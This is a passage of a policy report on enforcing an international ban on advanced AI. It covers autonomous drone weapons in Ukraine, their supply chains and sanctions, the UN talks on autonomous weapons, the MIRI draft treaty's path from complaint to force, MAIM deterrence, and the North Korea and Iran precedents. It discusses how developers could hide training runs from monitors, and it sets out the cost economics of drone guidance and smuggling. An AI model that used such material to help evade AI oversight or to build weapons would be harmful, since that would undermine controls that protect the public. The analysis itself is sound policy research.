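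Evidence of drones selecting their own targets is thin. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 and could attack without a link to an operator. The manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack, and the panel did not show that a drone had killed anyone autonomously. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, searched for and selected targets itself. Activists say such weapons have been used in attacks in a few places but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Outsiders often can't verify these claims. Public information does not always show how far a person was involved in a particular attack, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

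Coordinated drone groups are also at an early stage. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found only small-scale experiments in which drones communicated and adapted together. *Ukranian Drones*, a long report from the front that a private website reposted in January 2026, describes a Ukrainian system that lets one pilot launch dozens of drones and hold them in the air near a target. In the training it describes, pilots still flew the attacks by hand.

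### Numbers and results in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best-documented case, although most of the figures come from its government or from companies that sell to it. CSIS reports that the country built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and that its forces began buying 10,000 with AI features that year, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the number built. For 2025, the Defence Ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV (first-person-view) drones, which pilots steer by live video from an onboard camera, on a budget of about $2.6 billion, or a little under $600 each.

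By the end of 2025 one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 modules that take over a drone's steering near the target, according to *Ukrainian Drones*. That was enough for about 1 per cent of planned drone purchases. The same report found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

Use of small autonomous weapons grew in 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) describes a government test in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. Six of seven companies passed by scoring at least two hits in three attempts. The test included at most 21 flights, so it shows that the technology works but not how often it would work in battle.

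Brave1, the government agency that helped run the test, also said that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since January. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* repeats the claim, but neither report gives a starting number. Hits by all drones roughly doubled between January and June, according to *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026), so the AI-guided share probably grew about fivefold. If guided drones accounted for 1 per cent of hits in January, they would have accounted for about 5 per cent by the time of the test.

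The totals for all drones are better documented. The ministry counted 819,737 hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026), and more than 2 million in 2026 by 19 November. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, explains that soldiers upload a video of each hit and Brave1's specialists check it. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary wartime claim, but the checkers work for the same government, units earn points for hits that they can spend on new equipment, and a hit does not always destroy the target.

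Sources disagree about how much automatic guidance helps. CSIS reports, based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, that it raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, so ordinary drones may do somewhat better than CSIS suggests. In *Ukranian Drones*, Ukrainian technicians said that AI-guided weapons were brittle and less accurate than those flown by a skilled pilot. These accounts are compatible if guidance mainly helps when jammers cut the pilot's radio link or when the pilot is a beginner. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the guided drones in 30 minutes to a day.

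The hit rates also indicate how much a buyer would pay for guidance. The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. If an unguided drone costs $600 and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs $4,000. A guided drone that hits 75 per cent of the time is worth up to $3,000, which leaves $2,400 for the guidance module. If unguided drones hit 30 per cent of the time, closer to RUSI's figure, the module is still worth up to $900. A smuggler could therefore charge more for the module than the rest of the drone costs and still find buyers.

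### Why computing thresholds miss these weapons

The small image-recognition networks described earlier need about 10¹⁰ operations to examine one picture. During training, the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights, which roughly triples the work to 3 × 10¹⁰. Common public training sets contain around 10⁵ pictures, and a full training run goes through them a few hundred times, for a total of about 3 × 10⁷ picture views. The training therefore takes roughly:

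3 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10⁷ ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is one ten-thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft treaty. An H100 could do that much computation in about 40 minutes at the cautious rate used earlier, and a home computer could do it in a few hours.

Better data would not change the result much. Averre reports that a Ukrainian training platform, Avengers Labs, holds about 5 million labelled battlefield images. Training on all of them in the same way would take around 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still only 1/200 of the threshold. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies instead train small models on small datasets so that the models run quickly on cheap chips. They often start from open-source programs, which further reduces the computing they need.

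A coalition could lower the threshold to 10¹⁸ FLOP, but it would then have to monitor students, farm-robot companies and anyone else who trained a program to recognise objects. It would do better to look for explosives, finished weapons and unusual orders for parts.

### Where the parts come from

Investigators who take apart crashed drones can often identify who made the parts. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, examined Iranian-made drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and published its findings in November 2022. It documented more than 500 components from over 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. Companies based in the United States had made 82 per cent of the components. RUSI had found a similar pattern that August in 27 Russian weapons and military systems, which contained at least 450 foreign components.

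A company's nationality can mislead, because many American chips come from Asian factories and pass through several distributors. A list of brands also gives each component equal weight, although a drone can do without some more easily than others. Chinese suppliers are probably more important for the small drones that armies use in the largest numbers.

| Part | Ordinary uses | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
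| Processor | Phones, cameras, robots | American, European and Asian companies, with many factories in Taiwan and China |
| Camera | Phones, cars, security systems | Japan, South Korea, China |
| Electric motor | Hobby drones, models | China, which also makes about 90 per cent of the strongest magnets |
| Battery | Hobby drones, power tools | China |

Ukrainian intelligence said that most of the V2U's parts were Chinese and that its computer used a small Nvidia processor made for civilian robots. Such processors are far less powerful than the data-centre chips that a ban on advanced AI would count.

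Several traders usually handle the parts before they reach a weapons factory. In December 2022 RUSI and Reuters traced the supply of electronics for the Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone, to an importer in St Petersburg whose suppliers included a trading company in Hong Kong. In a later American case, Nikolay Goltsev admitted to illegally exporting electronics to Russia through two companies in Brooklyn. Some of the parts were the same types as those found in Orlan-10s. In January 2025 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

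Each attack with these weapons leaves debris, and a serial number on a motor or chip can lead investigators to a buyer. A coalition wouldn't have this advantage with stolen model weights. However, investigators usually find the buyer months after the sale, and cheap parts may have no serial number.

### Sanctions and China's export controls

Western sanctions made parts more expensive for Russia but did not stop it from getting them. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent below the level before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Much of this trade went through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Russia paid China for restricted goods rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while the prices other countries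 paid rose by 9 per cent.

This amounts to an extra cost of about 70 per cent. If it applied to every part of a $600 drone, the drone would cost about $1,030, which an army at war would readily pay. Russia's drone attacks grew despite the sanctions. Ukraine's air force counted more than 6,000 long-range drones in July 2025, up from a little over 400 in July 2024. Russia might have built even more without sanctions, but nobody can measure how many.

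China has more power over the supply of small drones. It introduced export controls on some drones, engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment in September 2023, and a year later it prohibited exports of other civilian drones if the exporter knew they were for military use. CSIS says China's ban on selling key drone and electronic parts to Ukraine was one of the pressures that shaped the Ukrainian industry. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in May 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine while still supplying Russia. The Chinese government denies supplying weapons to either side.

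In October 2024 China also imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, over sales to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier, rationed batteries to one per drone and did not expect a replacement supplier until the following spring. One government caused a shortage in a few weeks because it controlled a part that was hard to replace.

Ukraine responded by making more parts at home. In March 2025 a manufacturer called Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components. This shows that substitution is possible, although the Ukrainian army now uses more than 1,000 drones a day. A coalition that included China could therefore make mass production much slower and more expensive for a country without its own industry. Without China, it would probably achieve little more than the present sanctions have.

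### Armed groups and criminals

Armed groups have used civilian drones as weapons for about ten years. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone from the Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and the group also used drones to drop small explosives on Iraqi troops during the battle for Mosul. Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point showed in 2018 that the group had bought drones and parts from ordinary companies in several countries, partly through businesses that its members ran abroad.

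Criminal groups also began using explosive drones. Mexico's defence ministry counted five attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 by mid-August 2023. In Colombia, the authorities blamed dissidents from the former FARC guerrilla army for an attack in August 2025 in which a drone struck a police helicopter and 13 officers died. In Sudan's civil war between the army and a paramilitary force, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN report for this figure and says that some of the strikes involved semi-autonomous drones.

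Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminals can already buy or even make autonomous weapons. The UN human rights office has warned only that such weapons could become easier for armed and criminal groups to get, according to A News. The attacks in Iraq, Mexico and Colombia fit the UN office's more cautious view, since none of them is known to have needed more than a pilot and a radio link. People who attack a village or a police patrol seldom face the jammers that made automatic guidance attractive in Ukraine. If police forces bought more jammers, gangs would have more reason to look for drones that guide themselves.

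The technical barrier is falling too. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that Ukrainian volunteers such as the group Victory Drones are working to add AI to drones and reduce its cost. Volunteers with modest budgets can evidently do useful work, but these volunteers have an army to test their products and a government that wants them to succeed. A gang would have to work in secret and would learn much less about what had failed.

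### Weapons and specialists after a war

Weapons often leave a country after its war ends or its government collapses. When the Albanian state collapsed in 1997, looters took more than half a million weapons from army depots, and many reached guerrillas in neighbouring Kosovo. Some of the rifles used in the Paris attacks of November 2015 came from the Zastava factory in Serbia, which had armed Yugoslav forces. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in Libya in 2011, UN investigators looked into transfers of Libyan arms to more than 12 countries.

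Ukraine could become a similar source. If 1 per cent of the FPV drones it planned to buy in 2025 went missing, that would be 45,000 drones. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, found little large-scale smuggling of weapons out of Ukraine in the early years of the war but warned that this could change after a ceasefire. Soldiers need almost every drone they can get during the fighting.

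Leaked drones would be a shorter-lived problem than leaked rifles, which can work for half a century. Drone batteries deteriorate in storage within several years, although buyers can get replacements from civilian suppliers. The recognition software also becomes outdated, and CSIS found that it needs a continuous supply of new battlefield images because the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. A stolen drone might therefore work well against an ordinary lorry for years but soon become unreliable against an army that keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. Ukrainian companies encrypt the software to make it hard to copy. According to CSIS, an opponent can copy the hardware in weeks but would need much longer to develop equivalent software.

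Experienced people could keep the weapons useful. In December 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a network that had recruited former Colombian soldiers for the paramilitary side in Sudan's war. The recruits served as drone pilots and instructors, among other roles. Ukraine's security service has investigated reports that people linked to Latin American drug cartels joined foreign volunteer units to learn to fly attack drones. The next war to end after widespread drone use will leave many more skilled veterans than these cases involved.

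Grants like those for former Soviet weapons scientists could help, but the coalition should choose the recipients carefully. There are many pilots, and automatic guidance makes their skill less important. The engineers who write and update the software are fewer and harder to replace, but civilian robotics companies would want to hire many of them anyway.

### What has worked on guns and explosives

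Controls on shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles have worked relatively well compared with controls on other small weapons. The missiles have few makers and no civilian use, so governments can lock them up and buy or destroy the surplus. Since 2003 the United States has helped other countries destroy more than 40,000 of them. Even so, thousands disappeared in Libya. Ordinary rifles have been much harder to recover because so many people own them. Several years after weapons were looted in Albania, the country had collected fewer than half of them.

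Drone parts may be most comparable to bomb-making chemicals, since most buyers of both have innocent purposes. The European Union bans shops from selling the more dangerous forms of some of these chemicals to the general public, and it requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. These rules give the police leads with little inconvenience to most customers. No one knows how many attacks they have prevented, partly because many attackers in Europe have used knives or vehicles.

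Controls worked less well in Afghanistan, where the government banned a common fertiliser in 2010 because insurgents used it in roadside bombs. Smugglers kept bringing it in from Pakistan, bomb-makers increasingly switched to another chemical, and bombings did not fall in the next two years. This was a hard test because the ban covered only one country, with open borders and an active war, but controls on drone parts would often have to work in similar places.

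Manufacturers can also restrict their products. In 2017 the Chinese company DJI programmed its drones not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria. The restriction didn't affect other companies' drones, and skilled users found ways to remove it. In January 2025 DJI ended most of its automatic no-fly zones in the United States and left pilots to follow the rules themselves.

These cases suggest that a coalition should strictly control military explosives and detonators, which few civilians need, and apply lighter rules to motors and cameras. Sellers of drone parts could report large orders from unknown customers, as chemical sellers do. A full ban on the parts would burden millions of legitimate buyers and encourage new suppliers. None of these measures would completely end a capable group's access, but they would make large purchases riskier and easier for the police to notice.

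### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. All 128 members must agree to any new protocol, and they last adopted one in 2003.

A group of government experts worked on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chairman said in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026). The report lists elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it should be legally binding. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations but thought it left out some of the progress made. The group reached consensus only after American and Russian delegates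 had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

The treaty's members then met at a review conference that ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to begin negotiating binding rules. Around 100 countries backed such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports. The members settled for two more years of work by an expert group, which is to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

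Diplomats told the Guardian, according to RBC-Ukraine, that the Russian delegation deliberately delayed the talks while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Some delegates argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Those laws already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. The ICRC replies that these duties are hard to fulfil because users of autonomous weapons often can't predict what the weapons will strike.

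The American position has hardened. In 2023, five states, including Russia and India, voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN committee, but the United States did not, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Two years later, the United States joined Russia and Israel in voting against informal discussions of military AI, a broader subject. In that vote, 167 states were in favour and five against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

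China and Ukraine, by contrast, appear to have moved toward supporting a new protocol. China abstained in a 2023 vote on autonomous weapons and Ukraine in a 2024 vote, but RBC-Ukraine now lists both among the states that support a protocol or are ready to. China may give up little by supporting one. In past talks it proposed banning only weapons that are fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched and able to change their own behaviour in unexpected ways, and almost no existing drone meets that description.

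The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want much broader rules, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict most others. A drone could legally choose tanks as targets by itself, within limits, but not soldiers. That rule is clear enough for a commander who intends to obey it, but a software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one.

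Some observers and former military officers want willing states to negotiate outside the 1980 treaty, where no single government could block them. Governments concluded the 1997 landmine treaty this way in little more than a year, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several European members have since left. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage factories in member countries from making them and banks from financing them. It would have less influence on the armies that use the most drones, and almost none on gangs.

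### The case for and against survival

The knowledge and equipment behind small autonomous weapons are too widespread for any ban to remove them. Recognition programs are open source and can be trained on a home computer, and the parts are used in many civilian products. An armed group needs only a few working drones for an assassination or an attack on a power station. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. If controls cut production to 1 per cent of that number, the 45,000 drones still made each year would be more than 170 times the number of drone attacks that Mexico recorded in the first seven and a half months of 2023.

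The same cut would greatly reduce the value of these weapons to a large army. Ukraine recorded about 8,300 drone hits a day in October 2026, while 45,000 drones a year would supply only about 120 a day, and some would miss. The army would also lose much of the battlefield imagery used to keep the software up to date. RUSI's researchers have found that drones work best together with artillery. A group with a few drones and no artillery would therefore get less from each drone than the Ukrainian army does.

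A ban on advanced AI could also increase demand for small autonomous weapons. A government that gave up frontier models for planning and hacking might spend the money on drones, which the ban would still allow. Russia and Ukraine would have particular reason to do this because they built large drone industries during their war. But engineers would lose the use of frontier models for writing software and labelling pictures. This would probably slow them down rather than stop them, because permitted models can help with much of the same work.

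Small autonomous weapons would very probably survive as tools of crime, terrorism and small wars. Whether they were still used in large numbers would depend on separate limits on drone production, and above all on China's willingness to enforce them. Such limits could break down quickly. One of NORDA's founders had earlier run a volunteer project that began in early 2023 and grew to make 200 drones a month, and Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024. A coalition that destroyed every military drone would have to keep monitoring civilian factories, since a government could switch many of them back to making weapons within months.

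## Responding to violations

Inspectors who find a hidden data centre, or a civilian factory that has gone back to making weapons, can only report it. Governments then have to decide whether the evidence is good enough, what to demand and how far to go if the violator refuses. They also have to act before the violator finishes.

### From complaint to force in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft treaty covers this sequence in two articles, one on disputes and one on "protective actions", its term for sanctions, sabotage and force.

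| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Acknowledgement within 36 hours | Any member |
| Clarification | 5 days | The accused government |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of the order | The United States and China together |
| Finding and penalty | None | The United States and China together |
| Protective action | None | Any member, with a review afterwards |

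The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused government ten days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues cut this to five and say even that may be too long. If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it can take the case to an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. Once the Council orders an inspection, officials from another member can watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

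After finding a violation, the Council could demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. Members could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that used force would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or try to overthrow the other government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that followed these rules.

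A case that went through clarification and inspection could take six days, plus the time the Council needed to decide. That is very fast for diplomacy, but much longer than the 35-hour training run in the earlier example. Members would therefore often be tempted to call a case an emergency and skip the early steps.

### Vetoes, pretexts and the law of self-defence

The Council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, and the draft would work best against smaller countries. If the United States or China cheated, the other could still take protective action alone, but it would be attacking a nuclear-armed state.

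The draft also makes it fairly easy to justify force. A member needs only "credible evidence", which the draft does not define, and any unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. That presumption would apply to a university that carelessly broke the limit as well as to a secret military programme. The Council could later rule that an attack was unnecessary or disproportionate, but the United States or China could block that ruling too.

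A campaign can also expand beyond its stated purpose. President Trump has long insisted that the war he and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 was meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) recounts that the opening strikes killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The MIRI draft forbids attempts at regime change, but a government under attack would have little reason to believe its attackers would comply.

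International law is a further obstacle. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack, and its owner may never use it as a weapon. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. Members of an AI treaty could promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, but the Charter overrides other treaties, and the promise would not bind countries outside the agreement. The Security Council could authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto it.

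Scher and colleagues reply that governments will protect themselves whatever a treaty says. They think it is safer to specify in writing when force is acceptable, because violators then know what to expect and attackers can be held to rules. This is a reasonable argument for clear warnings, but it does not make the strikes lawful.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists think threats could restrain AI development even without a ban. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

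Under MAIM, a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence fears that the rival will dominate everyone or lose control of the system, so it prepares to sabotage the project. It might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. The rival expects this, so it slows down or negotiates. To keep the threats from starting a war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each response, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

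The threat works only if governments can see what their rivals are doing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a developer could spread training over many sites or put a data centre underground. Even if rivals could see a project, they might not be able to tell how dangerous its model was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes a similar criticism. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that most AI companies have weak security against spies. Their answer is more convincing for today's largest sites than for smaller hidden ones.

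Critics also doubt that governments could agree on red lines. Wildeford and Delaney argue that everyone recognises a nuclear launch, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one clear line at AI systems doing AI research entirely without people. They add that vague lines can deter too. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack.

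David Abecassis of MIRI thinks automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. Nobody has watched such a process from start to finish, so neither side can settle the point.

The threat may not be believable. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers made their projects resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object instead that a country loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or is sabotaged for ignoring it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that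 protecting a project from sabotage takes money and time, which slows it down, and that a country willing to accept this reveals its intentions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why the nuclear comparison is weak. A government considering a nuclear first strike has a chance π of destroying the enemy's weapons. If it fails, it suffers damage D from retaliation, and acting also has a fixed cost I. The strike pays only if victory is worth more than:

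V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has an even chance of success, victory must be worth 102. If the enemy can hide most of its missiles and the chance falls to 5 per cent, victory must be worth 1,920, so waiting is much safer. In the model's AI race, the winner is so dominant that the loser cannot retaliate, so this reason for waiting disappears. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM does not rest on retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, which makes Iran a useful test of their idea.

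### North Korea

North Korea joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in February 1993, and a month later North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The US government considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon in 1994, but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul.

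In a deal the two governments made that October, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, the longest clear delay that any measure achieved in this case. The deal's critics point out that North Korea took the oil while secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. Its defenders reply that the first North Korean bomb used plutonium, and that plutonium production resumed only after the deal collapsed.

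The United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme within a week of the test and its toughest ones in 2016 and 2017. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korean exports fell by 86 per cent in 2018. The sanctions may have kept the arsenal smaller, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute still estimated it at about 50 warheads in 2025.

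MIRI has described North Korea as a good example of how countries can deal with another country that pursues a dangerous technology, but the draft treaty acknowledges that sanctions did not stop the programme. The sanctions came late, and North Korea had powerful allies. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

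### Iran

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. In the meantime, Iran built and ran the plant's first centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

The United States and Israel reportedly then tried sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm, made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The *New York Times* journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that American officials estimated it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, although some experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued a year later that the worm had achieved little, because Iran's output of enriched uranium had grown during the same period.

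The 2015 agreement had a clearer effect. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up almost all its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The US government estimated that Iran's breakout time, here the time to make enough uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to at least a year. Opponents objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, but the United States left sooner, in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. In February 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

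The 2015 agreement also included a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, although Russia and China called the move invalid. By then Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits for six years. Any delay the renewed sanctions caused to Iran's nuclear program is hard to measure because war began again five months later.

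An AI treaty could copy this rule, so that penalties would start automatically unless the Council stopped them. The MIRI draft instead requires consensus before any penalty. To adopt automatic penalties, the United States and China would each have to accept that the rule might be used against them.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Trump claimed the programme was "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by US military intelligence put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. So far, the longer estimate looks more accurate for the damaged plants. In October 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild them.

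But because of the strikes, the agency also lost most of its knowledge of the programme. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors had worked in Iran almost daily before the attacks. They can no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA thinks could yield up to ten weapons after further enrichment. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) adds that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and cannot confirm where it is.

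Nuclear sites came under attack again in the 2026 war. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the inspectors really wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked. Without inspections, outsiders can't tell how much further the second round of strikes set back Iran's nuclear program.

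The strikes on Iran are the closest precedent for protective action by a coalition enforcing an AI ban. Data centres would be easier targets than enrichment halls under a mountain, but bombing a data centre after training had finished would destroy only the chips, and copies of the weights could survive elsewhere. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings against Iran. This may strengthen the old objection that inspections reveal targets to an enemy.

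### Firms and individuals

Companies, smugglers and researchers in countries that accepted a ban would be easier to punish than governments. The MIRI draft leaves the penalties to each country but requires them to be strong enough to deter violations. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

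Research on ordinary crime suggests that better detection would deter violations of the ban more than harsher sentences would. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. On Nagin's evidence, a 20 per cent chance of a two-year sentence should deter more than a 2 per cent chance of a 20-year one, even though both average 0.4 years in prison.

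Results from programmes built on this idea have been mixed. In Hawaii, courts began jailing people on probation for a few days immediately after each violation. In a randomised trial, participants were 55 per cent less likely to be arrested for a new crime within a year than people on normal probation. A larger trial at four sites on the US mainland found no clear reduction in arrests. Most of this evidence concerns street crime and drug use, so it may apply poorly to an engineer who works for a government or believes that the project will save the world.

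Informants could make detection more certain. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where informants can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 per cent elsewhere. The MIRI draft offers informants protection and asylum but not payment. Scher and colleagues fear that payment could look like bribing citizens to betray their countries. When the United States offered $20 million in November for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran called the offer "appalling" and said it might turn inspectors into American spies. Grossi had to assure Iran that his staff would protect its secrets. A coalition could reduce this problem by barring inspectors from collecting rewards.

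Losing a licence can hurt a company far more than a fine. In April 2018 the US government banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within a month. Trump intervened, partly as a favour to Xi, and the government lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid $1 billion and set aside another $400 million. AI companies depend just as heavily on chips and cloud services, so a coalition could shut one down quickly. But large companies would know that their governments might rescue them.

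### What breakout time requires

A response can prevent a violation only if it works before the violator finishes. If the violator needs *m* months, then

detection + decision + time for the response to work < *m*

Suppose a government has hidden 20,000 H100s and wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, about two and a half times the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At the cautious rate used earlier, training would take 145 days, or nearly five months. If building the secret site takes a year, *m* is about 17 months. Suppose foreign intelligence finds the site in month 9 and the coalition takes one month to inspect it and agree on a response.

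| Response | Assumed time to work | Month in which it works | Prevents the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 41 months | 51 | No |
| Cyber sabotage | 4 months | 14 | Yes |
| Air strike | 1 month | 11 | Yes |

The figure for sanctions is the time between the UN's toughest measures against Iran, in June 2010, and the first interim nuclear deal, in November 2013. The figures for sabotage and an air strike are guesses, and either attack could fail. Early detection matters most in this example. If the coalition discovered the site only in month 15, after training had begun, sabotage would come too late and an air strike would arrive just as the run ended.

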